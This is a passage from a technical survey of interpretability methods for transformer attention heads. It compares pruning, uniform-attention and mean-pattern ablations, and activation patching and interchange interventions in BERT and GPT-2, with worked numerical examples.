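The two studies trained their models separately, so small differences between the columns mean little. With 58 or more heads left, choosing heads at random works about as well as using the gates, so a head's survival to that point is weak evidence that it is special. With 36 or fewer left, pruning with gates loses only about half as much performance as pruning at random. By then it seems to matter which heads are left, although removing them gradually may also help.

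Models trained from scratch with few heads did worse than pruned ones at every size, so some heads may be useful while a model is learning and unnecessary later. They may not be needed for long, since *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020) reports that removing heads before training lowers quality, but that a large Turkish-English model could lose up to three-quarters of its heads early in training with an average loss of 0.1 BLEU.

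### Does "pruned last" mean "most important"?

Voita and colleagues noticed that the heads' functions changed as the number of heads fell. Positional heads, for instance, began to track grammatical relations as well. Because they labelled the surviving heads by what they did in the pruned model, a head labelled syntactic may have been purely positional in the original. Their result is therefore good evidence that the functions survive pruning, but weaker evidence that the heads that first performed them survive.

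The penalty on each head encourages this kind of merging. Suppose two heads each do a different job, losing either job raises the translation loss by 0.3, and the penalty *λ* is 0.2 per head. If the weights are fixed, removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 and lowers the penalty by 0.2, so both stay. But if further training lets one head do both jobs, with the loss rising by only 0.1, removing the other becomes worthwhile, even though the two were equally important at first. The remaining head may be the one that could more easily learn a second job.

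Even without drift, redundancy can make the order of pruning misleading. Several heads in these models tracked the same grammatical relation, and pruning can remove one of two interchangeable heads early and keep the other until the end.

The relevance ranking supports the team's reading, since they computed it on the original model and it also put many of the labelled heads near the top. But relevance propagation distributes a score using rules that ignore the network's non-linear functions, without removing any heads, so it doesn't show whether another head would make up for a missing one.

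Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, zeroed single heads before and after pruning a model with the same kind of gates. The model summarizes news articles, and they measured quality with ROUGE, a score for overlap with a human-written summary. Before pruning, zeroing a single head made no significant difference, except for one head that the model's design reserves for copying words from the article. They then pruned 34 of the 64 heads studied, which lowered the main ROUGE score only from 38.76 to 38.67. In the pruned model, zeroing any one of six heads caused a significant drop.

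Most of those six heads attended to a fixed relative position. They may have become important because their backups had been pruned, because further training had expanded their role, or both. Either way, zeroing heads in the original model could not detect their importance in the pruned one.

The summarization results also only partly agree with the translation ones. All the heads that attended to neighbouring words survived pruning, but a head that attended to place names was pruned, even though it had seemed obviously useful for summarizing news. A second model with a different random starting point never developed such a head.

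### Retrained and frozen models

Pruning with further training tests how few heads a model of this design needs and what those heads end up doing, whereas pruning a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed, tests what that model relies on. The same head can matter a great deal by one measure and very little by the other.

Baan and colleagues changed most of their model's heads to sparsemax attention, which can give words a weight of exactly zero. Nine heads now made a significant difference when zeroed one at a time, so the new model seemed to depend more on individual heads. Yet the gates could remove 43 of its 64 heads, compared with 34 before. One of the few encoder heads left attended almost exclusively to the word "the".

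*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* suggests that this difference in method explains why studies disagree. Studies that disable heads in a fixed model have mostly found little connection between how readable a head's pattern is and how important the head is, while Voita's team, who let the other heads adapt, found a strong one. Prasanna and colleagues found a near-zero correlation in BERT, which fits this explanation because they kept the weights fixed while pruning. But they also used a different model, different tasks and a much cruder way of labelling heads, so whether the other heads could adapt may not be the only reason the results differ.

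There is a good argument for letting the other heads adapt. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a transformer to work with one head switched off, and several heads may carry out a single operation together. Damage from removing one of them may reflect how the operation happened to be split among them rather than a need for that head's function. If a function reappears in another head whenever further training could have dropped it, the task probably needs it. This is the strongest reading of the translation results.

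Freezing the weights keeps the heads from drifting during pruning, so whatever an experimenter finds is at least true of the original model. Researchers studying language models have continued to infer the functions of the heads that survive pruning. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), for example, sorts surviving heads by which name in a sentence they attend to and whether they raise or lower the score of the correct answer. Such labels apply to the original model only if pruning has left the heads unchanged.

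Learned gates don't require retraining. Li and colleagues built one version of their pruning method that learns which heads to keep while leaving every other weight unchanged, and another that trains the weights at the same time. Both did better than earlier methods of the same type, particularly when few heads remained. In general, methods that also trained the weights kept more of the model's performance for a given number of heads. They are therefore better for producing a small model, but they do better because they can change the model, and an experimenter trying to explain the original model has to avoid changing it.

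## Making a head's attention uniform instead of zeroing its output

An experimenter can also disable a head's attention pattern while keeping the model's weights fixed and letting the head still produce output. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues did this with the base version of BERT in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019). For an input of *L* tokens, they set every attention weight in the head to 1/*L*. They wanted to remove the learned pattern while "maintaining the information flow of the original model".

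### What a uniform head writes

When every weight is 1/*L*, the head's weighted sum of values becomes

*r<sub>i</sub>* = (1/*L*) Σ<sub>j</sub> *v<sub>j</sub>*

The right-hand side does not depend on *i*, so the head writes the same vector at every position. In the sentence "He was becoming agitated", for example, the values of the four words might be the single numbers 8, 2, 1 and 1. At "agitated", the intact head might put a weight of 0.7 on "he" and 0.1 on each of the other three words, giving an output of 6. At every word, uniform attention gives 3 and zeroing the head gives 0.

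Uniform attention preserves whatever all the values share, because the weights still sum to 1. Later layers that depend on the head for a constant still get it if that constant is part of every value. The average also carries information about which words are in the sentence, and mean ablation would remove that information. In the example, "he" supplies 2 of the 3. But "agitated" no longer gets more of "he" than "was" does.

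This makes uniform attention look like the gentler intervention, but it is gentler only if the plain average resembles what the head normally writes. (The reverse intervention also exists: *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes zeroing a head's output while holding all attention patterns fixed.)

### Disabling BERT's heads one at a time

Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on seven GLUE tasks, then disabled each head in turn. On every task, disabling some heads raised the score and disabling others lowered it. The gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 percentage points on STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, to 1.2 points on MRPC, where it judges whether one sentence paraphrases the other.

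They also disabled whole layers. Making attention uniform in all 12 heads of the first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a small dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. On the much larger QNLI and MultiNLI datasets, disabling a layer lowered accuracy by up to 0.2 points.

The gains are weak evidence that these heads were harmful. RTE has about 2,700 examples in total, so if a tenth of them are in the validation set, 3.2 points is about nine examples. The first layer was also the best of 12 layers compared on the same examples, and the team reported no significance tests like those Michel and colleagues used for zeroing.

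Disabling a random head also improved MRPC and RTE scores on average, and choosing the best result can't explain that. But the same few borderline examples could account for many of those gains, since every head was tested on the same small datasets.

### The two heads that tracked semantic relations

Kovaleva and colleagues also looked for linguistic heads, using FrameNet, a database in which annotators have marked the roles that go with particular words. "Sell", for example, goes with a buyer, a seller and goods. The team selected 473 sentences of at most 12 tokens, leaving out those in which the linked words were less than two tokens apart, so that a head could not score well just by attending to the next word.

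For each head in pre-trained BERT, they took the largest attention weight between the linked words in each sentence and averaged it over all the sentences. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. The team noted that both were above the 99th percentile, but one or two of any 144 numbers will be, so uniform attention is a more useful comparison. Ignoring special tokens, it would give each token a weight of 0.083 in a 12-token sentence and 0.125 in an 8-token one. These heads therefore seem to favour the relation, though not overwhelmingly, and the team called the evidence limited.

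Disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any of the GLUE tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on this semantic information.

The result shows that a head's attention pattern can track a relation without being necessary for a task, but BERT may still use the relation. The team disabled the two heads separately, so each may have compensated for the other. They had also identified the heads before fine-tuning, which can change attention patterns.

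The tasks may not require the relation either. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words in the inputs to BERT classifiers. On many GLUE tasks, 75% to 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same. If an answer stays the same after shuffling, it probably doesn't depend on who did what to whom. Kovaleva and colleagues found a similar shortcut in their STS-B and RTE models. Both relied on the same two heads, which put high weights on words that occurred in both sentences, so comparing the sentences word by word may be a good strategy for these tasks.

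Word order does matter for GLUE, however. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports that BERT did substantially worse on shuffled inputs in eight of the nine tasks, although it usually stayed well above chance. The exception was CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical and which Kovaleva and colleagues had left out. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found that various tasks outside GLUE need word order. Disabling the two heads on tasks like these would be a better test.

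Earlier in 2019, Toneva and Wehbe had tried uniform attention on a task that does depend on grammar, in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*. They first used it to study how well BERT's layers predicted the brain activity of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Uniform attention improved the predictions from the first six layers for contexts of up to 25 words. They then tested whether BERT, without fine-tuning, preferred the right verb form in sentences such as "the game that the guard hates is bad".

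They made attention uniform in one layer at a time. On 8 of 13 sentence types, at least one of the altered models did significantly better than the original. But the best layer to alter varied by sentence type, and the same change could help with one construction and hurt with another. Making attention uniform in layer 2 raised accuracy from 0.85 to 0.93 when a prepositional phrase separated subject and verb, but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.72 for one type of relative clause.

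So an early layer's learned attention may be unnecessary even for some grammatical judgments, at least while the other 11 layers keep theirs. Unlike Kovaleva, Toneva and Wehbe also replaced *W<sub>V</sub>* with an identity matrix, so their heads averaged the incoming vectors rather than the values BERT learned to compute from them.

### Zero and uniform attention on the same heads

Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, applied both baselines to the same heads. They used a BERT-large model (384 heads) fine-tuned on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. A clustering algorithm sorted the heads into four classes by how far away they attend and how much attention they give to special tokens and punctuation. Without further training, they then set all the attention weights in one class either to 0, which makes those heads output zeros, or to a uniform 1/*L*. The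 intact model's accuracy was 82.85%.

| Class | Share of heads | Mostly attends to | Accuracy, zero (%) | Accuracy, uniform (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 26% | Nearby words | 4.59 | 1.27 |
| Dense and vertical | 34% | Distant words, special tokens and punctuation | 73.33 | 9.13 |
| Dense | 26% | Distant words | 79.92 | 74.68 |
| Vertical | 13% | Special tokens and punctuation | 81.42 | 53.17 |

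Diagonal heads matter most under both baselines, and dense-and-vertical heads come second, with a loss of 9.5 points when zeroed and 73.7 when made uniform. The order of the other heads depends on the baseline. Vertical heads look least important when zeroed, with a loss of 1.4 points, but making their attention uniform lowers the score by 29.7 points, far more than it does for dense heads.

Guan and colleagues called the vertical heads insignificant and the dense-and-vertical heads crucial. The evidence for the first claim comes mainly from zeroing, while the evidence for the second is much stronger under uniform attention. The contrast between the two classes is less sharp in one respect when either baseline is used for both. Zeroing a third of the model's heads lowers performance by less than 10 points, while making attention uniform in the "insignificant" heads lowers it by almost 30.

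Uniform attention did more damage than zeroing in all four classes, even though it seems gentler. Under both baselines, a head writes the same thing at every position, so both remove any information the head conveyed by treating positions differently. The extra damage must come from the average that the uniform heads write. In Li and Janson's terms, this looks like spoofing, the insertion of wrong information.

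The vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT suggest why vertical heads are so badly affected. These heads attend mostly to tokens with short vectors, so they normally write very little. Suppose an input has ten tokens, and a head's transformed vector has a length of 0.1 for the separator and 2 for each of the other nine, all pointing in the same direction. If the head puts 0.91 of its attention on the separator and 0.01 on each other token, its output has a length of

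0.91 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.271

Zeroing the head changes its output from 0.271 to 0. Making its attention uniform raises the output to 1.81, a change of 1.539, which is more than five times as large. In a real model the vectors point in different directions and partly cancel, so the difference between the two changes may be smaller.

Uniform attention also lets rare words contribute more than common ones, because it gives every token the same weight and rarer words tend to have longer vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and vector length. Their measurements come from the base version of BERT, however, so they support this explanation of Guan's results but don't prove it.

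The result for dense heads is more surprising. Clark and colleagues described the output of BERT's broadest heads as roughly a "bag-of-vectors" representation, which is close to what uniform attention produces. But Guan's dense heads are those that attend to distant words, and they may still be selective about which ones. Small changes in about 100 heads may also add up.

A class of heads can also look unimportant only because another class is still active. Zeroing the vertical heads lowers accuracy by 1.4 points in the intact model, but by 16.5 points (from 73.33% to 56.87%) when the dense-and-vertical heads are already zeroed.

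Guan and colleagues got more specific results by blocking only part of the attention in a class of heads. Blocking the diagonal heads' attention within sentences lowered accuracy to 16.96%, while blocking their attention between sentences left it at 82.29%. When only the dense-and-vertical heads could attend between sentences, accuracy was 75.54%, compared with 10.11% when only the diagonal heads could. The diagonal heads therefore seem to supply mostly local information, while the dense-and-vertical heads seem to supply mostly information from other sentences.

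### Using each head's average pattern

A head's attention can also be held constant without making it uniform. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022), Hassid, Peng and colleagues replaced each head's attention with its average pattern over many texts. A head that usually attends to the separator still does, but it can no longer adjust its attention to the sentence. The researchers argued that this measures a model's reliance on input-dependent attention more accurately than pruning does.

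They replaced the attention patterns of all the heads in RoBERTa, a model similar in design to BERT, and trained a small classifier on top while keeping the model fixed. The table gives some of the base version's scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Original attention | Average patterns | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| MultiNLI | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
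| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Judging grammaticality | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Average patterns did better than zeros on all four tasks, most clearly on finding names. This suggests that Guan's uniform heads did so much damage because 1/*L* was an unusual pattern for them, rather than because the pattern was constant. The comparison is indirect, because Hassid and colleagues did not test 1/*L* and their classifiers could partly adapt to each change. The large drop on grammaticality shows that some tasks depend much more than others on attention that changes with the sentence.

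### Changing attention only at the pronoun

The damage from uniform attention also depends on how many positions it affects. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) made a head's attention uniform where it writes to a pronoun and left it unchanged everywhere else, "to minimize the disturbance".

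Their task requires the relation under study, because to translate the English "it" into German, a model has to know the gender of the noun that "it" refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. The team gave translation models several translations that differed only in the pronoun and checked whether each model scored the right one highest.

Making a head's attention uniform at the pronoun disrupts every relation that the head tracks from the pronoun. The team therefore also tried setting the weight on the noun directly and rescaling the other weights so that the total stayed at 1. If the noun has a weight of 0.5 and two other words have 0.3 and 0.2, lowering the noun's weight to 0.01 raises the others to 0.594 and 0.396. The two methods gave matching results, but only the second could separate one relation from another.

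For one decoder head in the smaller of two model families, lowering the attention weight to 0.01 reduced accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and raising it to 0.99 increased accuracy by more than 5. Other heads attended to the relation but had no measurable effect. In the multilingual model NLLB-200, several encoder heads linked the English pronoun to its noun during translation into French, but changing that link in any of them made no difference.

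Kovaleva's result therefore has a parallel on a task where the relation matters. A head can track the relation even if the model doesn't depend on that head's attention to it. Other heads may have supplied the same information, since the team changed only one head at a time. Some heads that normally ignored the noun could also help when forced to attend to it. Doing this to one head in NLLB-200 raised accuracy on German by about 3 points.

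## Swapping in activations from a contrasting sentence

Mąka and colleagues chose the attention weights of 0.01 and 0.99 themselves, just as earlier experimenters had chosen zeros or uniform weights. Experimenters can instead run the model on a second sentence and use the value the component takes there. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did this with GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to find out which parts of the model lead it to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" rather than "he".

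### Direct and indirect effects

Their method, causal mediation analysis, comes from the study of cause and effect in fields such as medicine. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin. The drug may then affect their health both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is the mediator. Vig and colleagues treated a change of wording in the prompt as the drug, GPT-2's prediction as the health outcome, and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin.

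They measured bias as a ratio, *y*, which is the probability of the continuation that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so *y* is about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, so *y* is about 13.1. The *total effect* of changing "nurse" to "man" is the relative change in the ratio:

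13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find out how much of this passes through a component *z*, the experimenter runs the model twice more, each time combining one prompt with the other prompt's value of *z*. The *natural direct effect* is the relative change in *y* when the prompt changes to "man" but *z* keeps its value from "nurse". The *natural indirect effect* is the relative change when the prompt stays at "nurse" but *z* takes its value from "man". The team averaged each effect over many prompts. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) explain in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* that "natural" means *z* takes a value it has on another real input instead of a constant such as 0.

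The first two ratios in the table are measured, and the last two are invented for a hypothetical component that doubles the ratio in either prompt when it switches from its "nurse" value to its "man" value.

| Prompt | Value of *z* | Ratio *y* | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | From "nurse" | 0.14 | – |
| Man | From "man" | 13.1 | Total: 92.6 |
| Man | From "nurse" | 6.55 | Direct: 45.8 |
| Nurse | From "man" | 0.28 | Indirect: 1 |

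Measuring the indirect effect is a form of activation patching that copies *z* from the "man" run into the "nurse" run. Measuring the direct effect also uses a patch, but copies *z* from the "nurse" run into the "man" run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) calls activation patching a variant of causal mediation analysis.

An experimenter can run the same network on the same sentence repeatedly, changing one thing each time, and compute the effect of each change directly. Doctors have to estimate a drug's effects from groups of people, because they can't give a patient the drug and withhold it at the same time.

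The direct and indirect effects in the table add up to 46.8, only about half the total, even though *z* does the same thing in both prompts. This is because the component multiplies the ratio, so its effect looks much bigger when the ratio is already high. The natural logarithm of *y* is the logit difference between "he" and "she". On that scale, the indirect effect of 0.69 and the direct effect of 3.85 add up to the total of 4.54. Later studies of GPT-2 mostly use logit differences, but Vig and colleagues used ratios, which matters for their claims about how components combine.

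### Swapping attention patterns on Winobias

To study attention heads, Vig's team used Winobias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The likely continuation is "was caring" if "she" is the nurse and "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. The team changed "she" to "he" and measured how much the ratio of "was screaming" to "was caring" rose.

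The mediator was a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence. They copied these weights from the run on "he" into the run on "she" and left the values unchanged. Like Kovaleva's uniform attention, this changes which tokens the head draws information from without removing its output, but here the new pattern is one the head produces itself when the pronoun is "he".

The total effect in GPT-2 small was 0.25, meaning that changing the pronoun raised the ratio by a quarter. In a copy of the model with random weights, it was 0.07. The team calculated these figures from 87 of the 160 examples, after dropping those with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. On all 160, the total effect was 0.115.

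A few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the others. The team then built a group of heads by repeatedly adding the one that increased the joint effect most. Swapping the patterns of just ten heads was enough to match the effect of swapping all 144, and the first six added came from layers 4 and 5. The team described gender bias in the model as sparse.

Ten heads can match the joint effect even though the other 134 also have effects, because those effects can cancel out. Many of the 134 did reduce the effect. For example, if the ten heads contribute +1 each, and the rest contribute +5 and −5 in total, the ten alone and the whole model both have an effect of +10. Mueller and colleagues found an extreme case among neurons when they studied subject-verb agreement in multilingual BERT. The total effect was close to 0 for simple sentences, but swapping a well-chosen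 subset of neurons produced an effect of about 340. They attributed the difference to many other neurons that weakly favoured the wrong verb.

Vig and colleagues also compared the sum of the heads' separate effects with the effect of swapping all the heads together. Across five sizes of GPT-2, the two differed by between 0.7% and 11.3%, so the team concluded that heads work mostly independently. For neurons, the joint effect was much larger than the sum, which they called synergy. When they swapped neurons at the position of the profession in 2,873 prompts like the one about the nurse, the separate effects in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3.

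The ratio scale could produce much of this contrast by itself. Suppose that 100 neurons each raise the ratio by 4.8%, regardless of what the others do. Their separate effects add up to 4.8, but their joint effect is 1.048<sup>100</sup> − 1, or about 108. Ten heads that each raise the ratio by 2.25% have separate effects that add up to 0.225 and a joint effect of 0.249, a difference of about 10%. In both cases the components are independent on the logit scale. Real neurons in successive layers carry some of the same information, so they are not fully independent, but the gap between 4.0 and 112.3 is not good evidence that neurons reinforce one another's effects.

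The team also found that a head's direct and indirect effects roughly add up to its total effect. They noted that a non-linear model does not guarantee this, and that it holds only if swapping the head's pattern makes about the same difference under either pronoun. When they plotted one difference against the other for every head and example, the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variation.

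In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) explain why the effects nearly add up here. They call the leftover part of the total effect the interaction. In the nurse table, it is 13.1 − 6.55 − 0.28 + 0.14 = 6.41, or 45.8 after dividing by 0.14. They prove that the interaction can be no larger than the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves. The first two are very small when the prompt changes from "she" to "he".

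Even when the effects roughly add up, a small interaction can make different heads look most important depending on the direction of patching. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched whole head activations in both directions, such as from "he" into "she" and from "she" into "he", and ranked the heads each way. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, but only 0.603 on gender bias.

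The heads with the largest effects also had attention patterns that were easy to interpret. Head 5-10 attended to the person who fits the stereotype, head 5-8 to the words after that person, and head 4-6 to the other person. Earlier work had linked head 5-10 to pronouns by examining its attention. By contrast, Kovaleva's two semantic heads tracked a relation without any visible effect on a task. The difference may be partly because the team here chose a task that depends on the relation.

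### Subject-verb agreement: clear neurons, unclear heads

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to grammar. GPT-2 has to continue "The athlete" with "confuses" rather than "confuse". The team changed the subject from singular to plural or the reverse, and measured the ratio of the originally wrong verb form to the originally right one. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures:

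| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The athlete *confuses* |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers *like* |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently *admire* |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately *avoids* |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars *approves* |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love *confuses* |

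The total effect here is the odds of the right verb over the wrong one after the singular subject, multiplied by the same odds after the plural subject, minus 1. If the right verb is 40 times as likely as the wrong one after the singular subject and 50 times as likely after the plural one, the total effect is 40 × 50 − 1 = 1,999. A fixed preference for one verb form cancels out. If GPT-2 always favoured the plural form by ten to one, the odds of the right verb would be 1/10 after the singular subject and 10 after the plural one, so the total effect would be 1/10 × 10 − 1 = 0. This is useful because Finlayson's team found that GPT-2 was consistently better with plural subjects.

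Total effects ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000 when the subject came right before the verb, compared with less than 250 for gender bias. They were even higher when adverbs came between the subject and the verb, and lower when another noun did, as in "The mother behind the cars". They were close to zero with random weights.

Finlayson and colleagues examined the 5% of neurons with the largest indirect effects in each layer. When the subject was next to the verb, the effects grew steadily towards the top of the model. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to 0 at the top. They concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which works only when the subject and verb are adjacent. XLNet, a model trained to predict words in many different orders, showed a single pattern.

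The two patterns may partly reflect the position of the swapped neurons. Vig's team had swapped neurons at the profession word, and if Finlayson's team likewise swapped them at the subject, adjacency would matter. In "The athlete", the subject is the last word of the prompt, so GPT-2 predicts the verb from that position and the top-layer neurons there feed directly into the prediction. In "The mother behind the cars", it predicts the verb from "cars". Top-layer neurons at "mother" can't affect that prediction, because there is no later layer to move their information to "cars". Mueller and colleagues, who found two patterns in several other languages and models, also left open whether a single mechanism provides information that the model uses differently in different sentences.

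The results for attention heads were less clear. In an appendix, Finlayson and colleagues report the indirect effect of every head in GPT-2 small. Heads in the upper-middle layers had the largest effects, but some were positive and others negative, and for most structures the sum over all heads was close to 0. Head 10-9 had a negative effect in most structures that separate subject and verb, and little effect when the two were adjacent. Head 11-11 was the most consistently positive, but its effects were usually small. The team concluded that the head effects "may simply be noise".

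At least one head must still carry the subject's number, singular or plural, to the end of the prompt, because GPT-2 strongly prefers the right verb after "The mother behind the cars" and only attention moves information between positions. One possible reason the experiment missed such heads is that several carry the same information, and the team swapped only one head at a time.

Another possible reason is that swapping the attention pattern doesn't swap the values the head reads. This is an inference, since no experiment here tests it. Finlayson's team followed Vig's method, in which the attention pattern is the mediator, and didn't define a different mediator for heads. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the subject, whether the subject is singular or plural. Its value at the subject is 1 for a singular noun and −1 for a plural one, and its values elsewhere are 0.

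| Intervention on the singular prompt | Head's result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Swap in the pattern from the plural prompt | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Swap in the whole output from the plural prompt | 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8 |
| Zero the output | 0 |

Swapping the attention pattern changes nothing, although this head carries the information GPT-2 needs. The problem is much smaller on Winobias, where the two prompts differ only in their last word, the pronoun. Each position in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the values at the earlier words are identical in both runs, and the pattern accounts for nearly everything a head does differently at the pronoun. In the agreement prompts, an earlier word changes, and so does its value.

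The rest of the appendix fits this explanation. Because swapping gave such weak results, Finlayson and colleagues also zeroed each head, and the trends were more consistent across structures. Head 0-10 always had a strong effect, and the top layers had a consistently positive effect except in the sentences with adverbs. Head 0-10 always attended to the second word of the prompt, and head 2-8 to the fifth. The subject is the second word in five of the six structures and the fifth word in the other, "The friend that the lawyers". A head that always attends to the same position has the same attention pattern for singular and plural subjects, so swapping its pattern can't show whether it carries information about grammatical number.

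The team instead suggested that attention's contribution in the lower layers depends on where important words appear, rather than on abstract sentence structure. This is compatible with those heads carrying grammatical number. But zeroing a head in the first layer also removes any constant output that later layers depend on, so the strong effect of head 0-10 may have little to do with agreement. Swapping the head's whole output between the singular and plural prompts would distinguish between the two explanations.

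### Interchange interventions

In April 2020, the same month as Vig's team, another group introduced nearly the same operation to study a different question. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020) tests whether BERT follows a particular algorithm when it classifies whether one sentence implies another. The algorithm stores the relation between two words in a variable. To test whether BERT also stores this relation, the researchers copied a vector from one example into another and checked whether BERT's answer changed as the algorithm would predict. They called this an interchange intervention.

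They considered 36 locations in BERT and chose the most promising, the vector for one of the two words at layer 3. They then searched for groups of examples within which BERT behaved like the algorithm, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37. Because they searched for groups that fit, the result supports only the partial match claimed in the title.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this into a general method. Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, *x* + *y* + *z*. The hypothesis is that it first computes *x* + *y* and stores the result at a location *L*<sub>1</sub>. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6), saves the vector at *L*<sub>1</sub>, and puts it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If *L*<sub>1</sub> holds *x* + *y*, the network should now give

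4 + 5 + 3 = 12

If the vector stood for the sum of all three numbers, the answer would be 15. The hypothesis passes if the network gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs. If every variable in the algorithm passes such a test, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning a simpler description that stays correct under interventions.

The interchange test is stricter than measuring an indirect effect. Vig and colleagues measured how far a swap moves the prediction, while Geiger and colleagues specified in advance what the new prediction should be. A large indirect effect shows that something in the component matters, but to pass the interchange test for all pairs, the component also has to contain a particular quantity and pass it on in a particular way.

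The stricter test needs a full hypothesis first. Geiger's team had one because they used an artificial dataset in which a known tree-structured algorithm assigns the labels. For example, it labels a pair of the form "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" as a contradiction. BERT got 88% of a difficult test set right, and the interchange interventions showed that it partly followed the algorithm's structure. An LSTM, an older type of network, got 46% right and showed no such structure.

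The terms have since merged. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but notes that some researchers also count ablations as activation patching.

### What a contrast isolates and what it hides

Swapping in an activation from a second prompt avoids the main problem with setting the activation to zero. In the toy case from the first section, the swapped-in value still includes the constant 5 that the later layers depend on, so the measured effect doesn't include the loss of it.

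A swap can also shift the model's prediction towards a particular verb. If zeroing a head makes "confuses" less likely, the head may have carried the subject's number, or zeroing it may have made the model worse in general. If swapping in a value from the plural prompt makes "confuse" more likely at the expense of "confuses", the value must have carried something that differs between the prompts and favours the plural verb.

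As with the Colosseum prompts in the first section, a swap can't detect anything the two prompts share, such as the work of a head that signals "a verb comes next" after both "The athlete" and "The athletes". Even zeroing such a head may not reveal it, because the outcome measure is the ratio of the probabilities of "confuses" and "confuse", which stays the same if both fall by the same factor. Finlayson and colleagues found that adding an adverb before the verb raised the probability of both forms, but raised the correct one more. The ratio reflects only the extra increase.

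The choice of contrast also determines which feature the experiment tests. "Nurse" and "man" differ in more than gender, because only "nurse" is an occupation. Some of the total effect of 92.6 may therefore come from GPT-2 responding to differences other than gender. The difference between "athlete" and "athletes" is much closer to a single feature.

An effect of zero is also hard to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026) takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. But the component may have a backup, or the experimenter may have swapped only the part of the component that doesn't carry the information, as with the attention patterns in the agreement study.

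### Agreement in newer models

Finlayson and colleagues found that many of the same neurons were important for different sentence structures. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) asked whether different types of agreement also share parts of a model. They studied 67 English grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including the largest GPT-2. The types of agreement were between subjects and verbs, between determiners and nouns ("these cats"), and between pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to.

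For each phenomenon, they had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They treated each number in the residual stream after each layer as a unit, and selected the 1% of units whose size at the last token differed most clearly between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they selected units separately on two halves of the data, the two sets overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon.

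Different types of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units on average, while agreement and other phenomena shared only 6% to 8%. The team found related patterns in Russian and Chinese. Among 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more of their units for subject-verb agreement. However, the agreement units also overlapped by 13% with units selected by replacing a noun or verb with a different one, which left the sentence grammatical but often odd. Part of the overlap between types of agreement may therefore come from units that respond to any unexpected word.

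When the researchers searched the outputs of attention and MLPs separately, they found the agreement units mostly in the MLPs. This resembles the earlier contrast between clear neurons and unclear heads, but the new method would also tend to miss heads that carry grammatical number, because it measures activations only at the last token of a complete sentence, usually after the verb. Units that respond to a mistake may differ from those that help the model choose the right verb.

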